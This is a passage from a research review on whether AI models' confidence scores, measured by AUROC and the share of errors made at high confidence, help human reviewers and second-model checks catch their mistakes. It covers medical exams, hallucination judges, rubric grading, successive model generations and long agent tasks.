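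Using a stronger model can also be a cheaper way to reduce errors than having people review a weaker model's answers. At a low reasoning setting and with no human review, the generative model GPT-6.1 Sol got 96.9% of the same questions right, leaving 40 errors. It cost less than a dollar more per 1,000 questions than Luna Decisions, which would need a person to check 292 answers to reduce its errors to 26. These are public exam questions, however, and Freyer and colleagues could not tell how much of this material any of the models had seen in training.

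A smaller medical test had similar results. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), 12 of Jev's 14 errors on English questions and 10 of its 12 errors on Spanish questions had probabilities below 0.90. Another decision model had an AUROC of 0.81 despite an ECE of 0.33, so its probabilities would be useful for ranking answers, but a threshold that treated them as true probabilities would not be useful.

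Discrimination was weaker when the models judged other models' writing. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 9,852 test items covering five kinds of mistake, such as contradicting a source or ignoring an instruction. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. Four of the five decision models made 10% to 30% of their errors at a probability of 0.90 or above. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, made 47% of its errors in that range, compared with 19% for Luna Decisions on the medical questions. GPT-6 Sol, a generative model that wrote out its own probabilities, made 69% of its errors in that range.

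Clef made only 10% of its errors at a probability of 0.90 or more, the smallest share, but it gave only a quarter of its verdicts a probability that high. A reviewer would have to check the other three quarters to catch 90% of its errors, while checking that many at random would catch 75%. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts a probability of 0.90 or more. Reviewing the remaining 12% would miss 69% of its errors, which is a serious problem, but it would catch 31%, compared with about 12% for a random sample of the same size.

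### When another model does the checking

Developers often send uncertain answers to a second model because human review is expensive. This lowers accuracy if the second model introduces more errors than it corrects. On SentiCoref, 90 of the 216 classifications in the least confident tenth were wrong. When Chatterjee and colleagues replaced all 216 with a second encoder's answers, they corrected 24 errors and introduced 59. A generative model, Gemma 3 27B, did better when they gave it the first model's output and the name of the person or organisation, correcting 11 errors and introducing 9.

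The second model may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three generative ones at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, using human grades as the answer key. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev's less confident verdicts were wrong more often, but its confidence separated correct from incorrect verdicts only weakly (AUROC 0.57 to 0.70). On the seventh, a set of learners' essays, its confidence did not help identify its errors.

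They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked how the three generative models had graded the same items. Of those 252 grades, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong grade. Some wrong grades are common mistakes, so they also calculated how often each generative model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. From those rates, they would have expected about 50% of the grades to match. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed and expected figures were 87% and 48%.

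On all seven sets, the generative models repeated a higher share of Jev's errors in its most confident group than in any other group. A two-stage system that passes on only uncertain verdicts never sends these confident errors to the second model, and sending them would rarely help because the second model would usually agree with Jev. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors.

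Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human graders, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the graders disagreed. When four models give the same grade and the graders are split, the models' grade may be defensible, or the models may all lack a convention that the graders were using. Rao and Callison-Burch also found some repeated errors on items where the graders were unanimous, and disagreement can't explain those.

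In the main test, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a generative model beat the best single model by at most 1.5 percentage points when the threshold was chosen on separate data. The main benefit was lower cost, since on most sets the combination matched the best generative model for less than half the price.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a chain of three decision models, in which the strongest passed its least confident verdicts on to another model. This raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound texts) by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the strongest model alone on three of the five kinds of mistake. On logical contradictions, the chain did best when the strongest model passed on nothing. How much a second model helps seems to depend on whether it correctly judges the cases the first is unsure about. A developer can only find this out by testing the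 two together on labelled examples.

### Successive generations of models

Few of these studies follow one line of models as it improves. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is an exception. It asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 MMLU questions and state their confidence in each answer. The last column below is an estimate from the normal curves, based on the paper's AUROCs and error counts.

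| Model | Errors in about 1,500 answers | AUROC | Estimated share of errors in the least confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 0.71 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 0.79 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 322 | 0.57 | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 0.77 | 37% |

Both newer models have a higher AUROC, so a reviewer would probably catch a larger share of their errors. The Opus comparison is especially useful because accuracy hardly changed. But each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.03 because each model made only about 80 errors. Almost all the gain came between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and AUROC then stayed flat.

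Cacioli also tracked the older models' confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70 or more. Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently got wrong. Its confidence barely fell on the ones it still got wrong, and averaged 91 on questions that it got wrong but Gemma 3 had got right. The rise in AUROC therefore came mainly from correcting confident errors rather than from lowering confidence in them. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but its confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89 to 81.

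He interprets the Opus result as better self-monitoring. But Opus 4.5's confidence fell by just as much, from 86 to 78, on the questions it had learned to answer correctly. The newer model may only have become better at recognising hard questions, which would still improve the review queue.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a much smaller comparison with 108 scored questions per model, found no steady improvement. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC. Another model made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. As models improve, tests will more often produce too few errors to analyze. A test of 1,000 questions gives only 50 errors at 95% accuracy and 10 at 99%, too few to measure precisely what share a confidence threshold catches. Testers will need harder questions or far larger samples.

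### Long agent tasks

One wrong step can cause an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, to fail. If a task has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and the agent can't undo them, only 36% of tasks would have no errors. If a reviewer checked the least confident 10% of steps and corrected every error found, that share would rise to 56% with an AUROC of 0.80 and 45% with an AUROC of 0.65. Better discrimination lets the reviewer catch only slightly more errors per step, but the benefit adds up over a long task.

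These assumptions don't hold in real tasks. An early mistake can make later steps wrong even if the agent carries them out correctly and with high confidence. An agent can also notice a failure and recover, so not every wrong step needs a reviewer. Reviews also have to happen before irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, so a system can't wait until the end of a task to find the least confident tenth of steps.

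The studies by Chatterjee, Wang, Freyer, Liu, Rao and their colleagues all score single decisions, so we can't assume their catch rates apply to agents. A direct test would record an agent's confidence before each action, have people mark which actions led to failure, and count how many failures a fixed amount of review would have prevented. Repeating the test with successive models on the same tasks would show whether the remaining failures are getting harder to catch.
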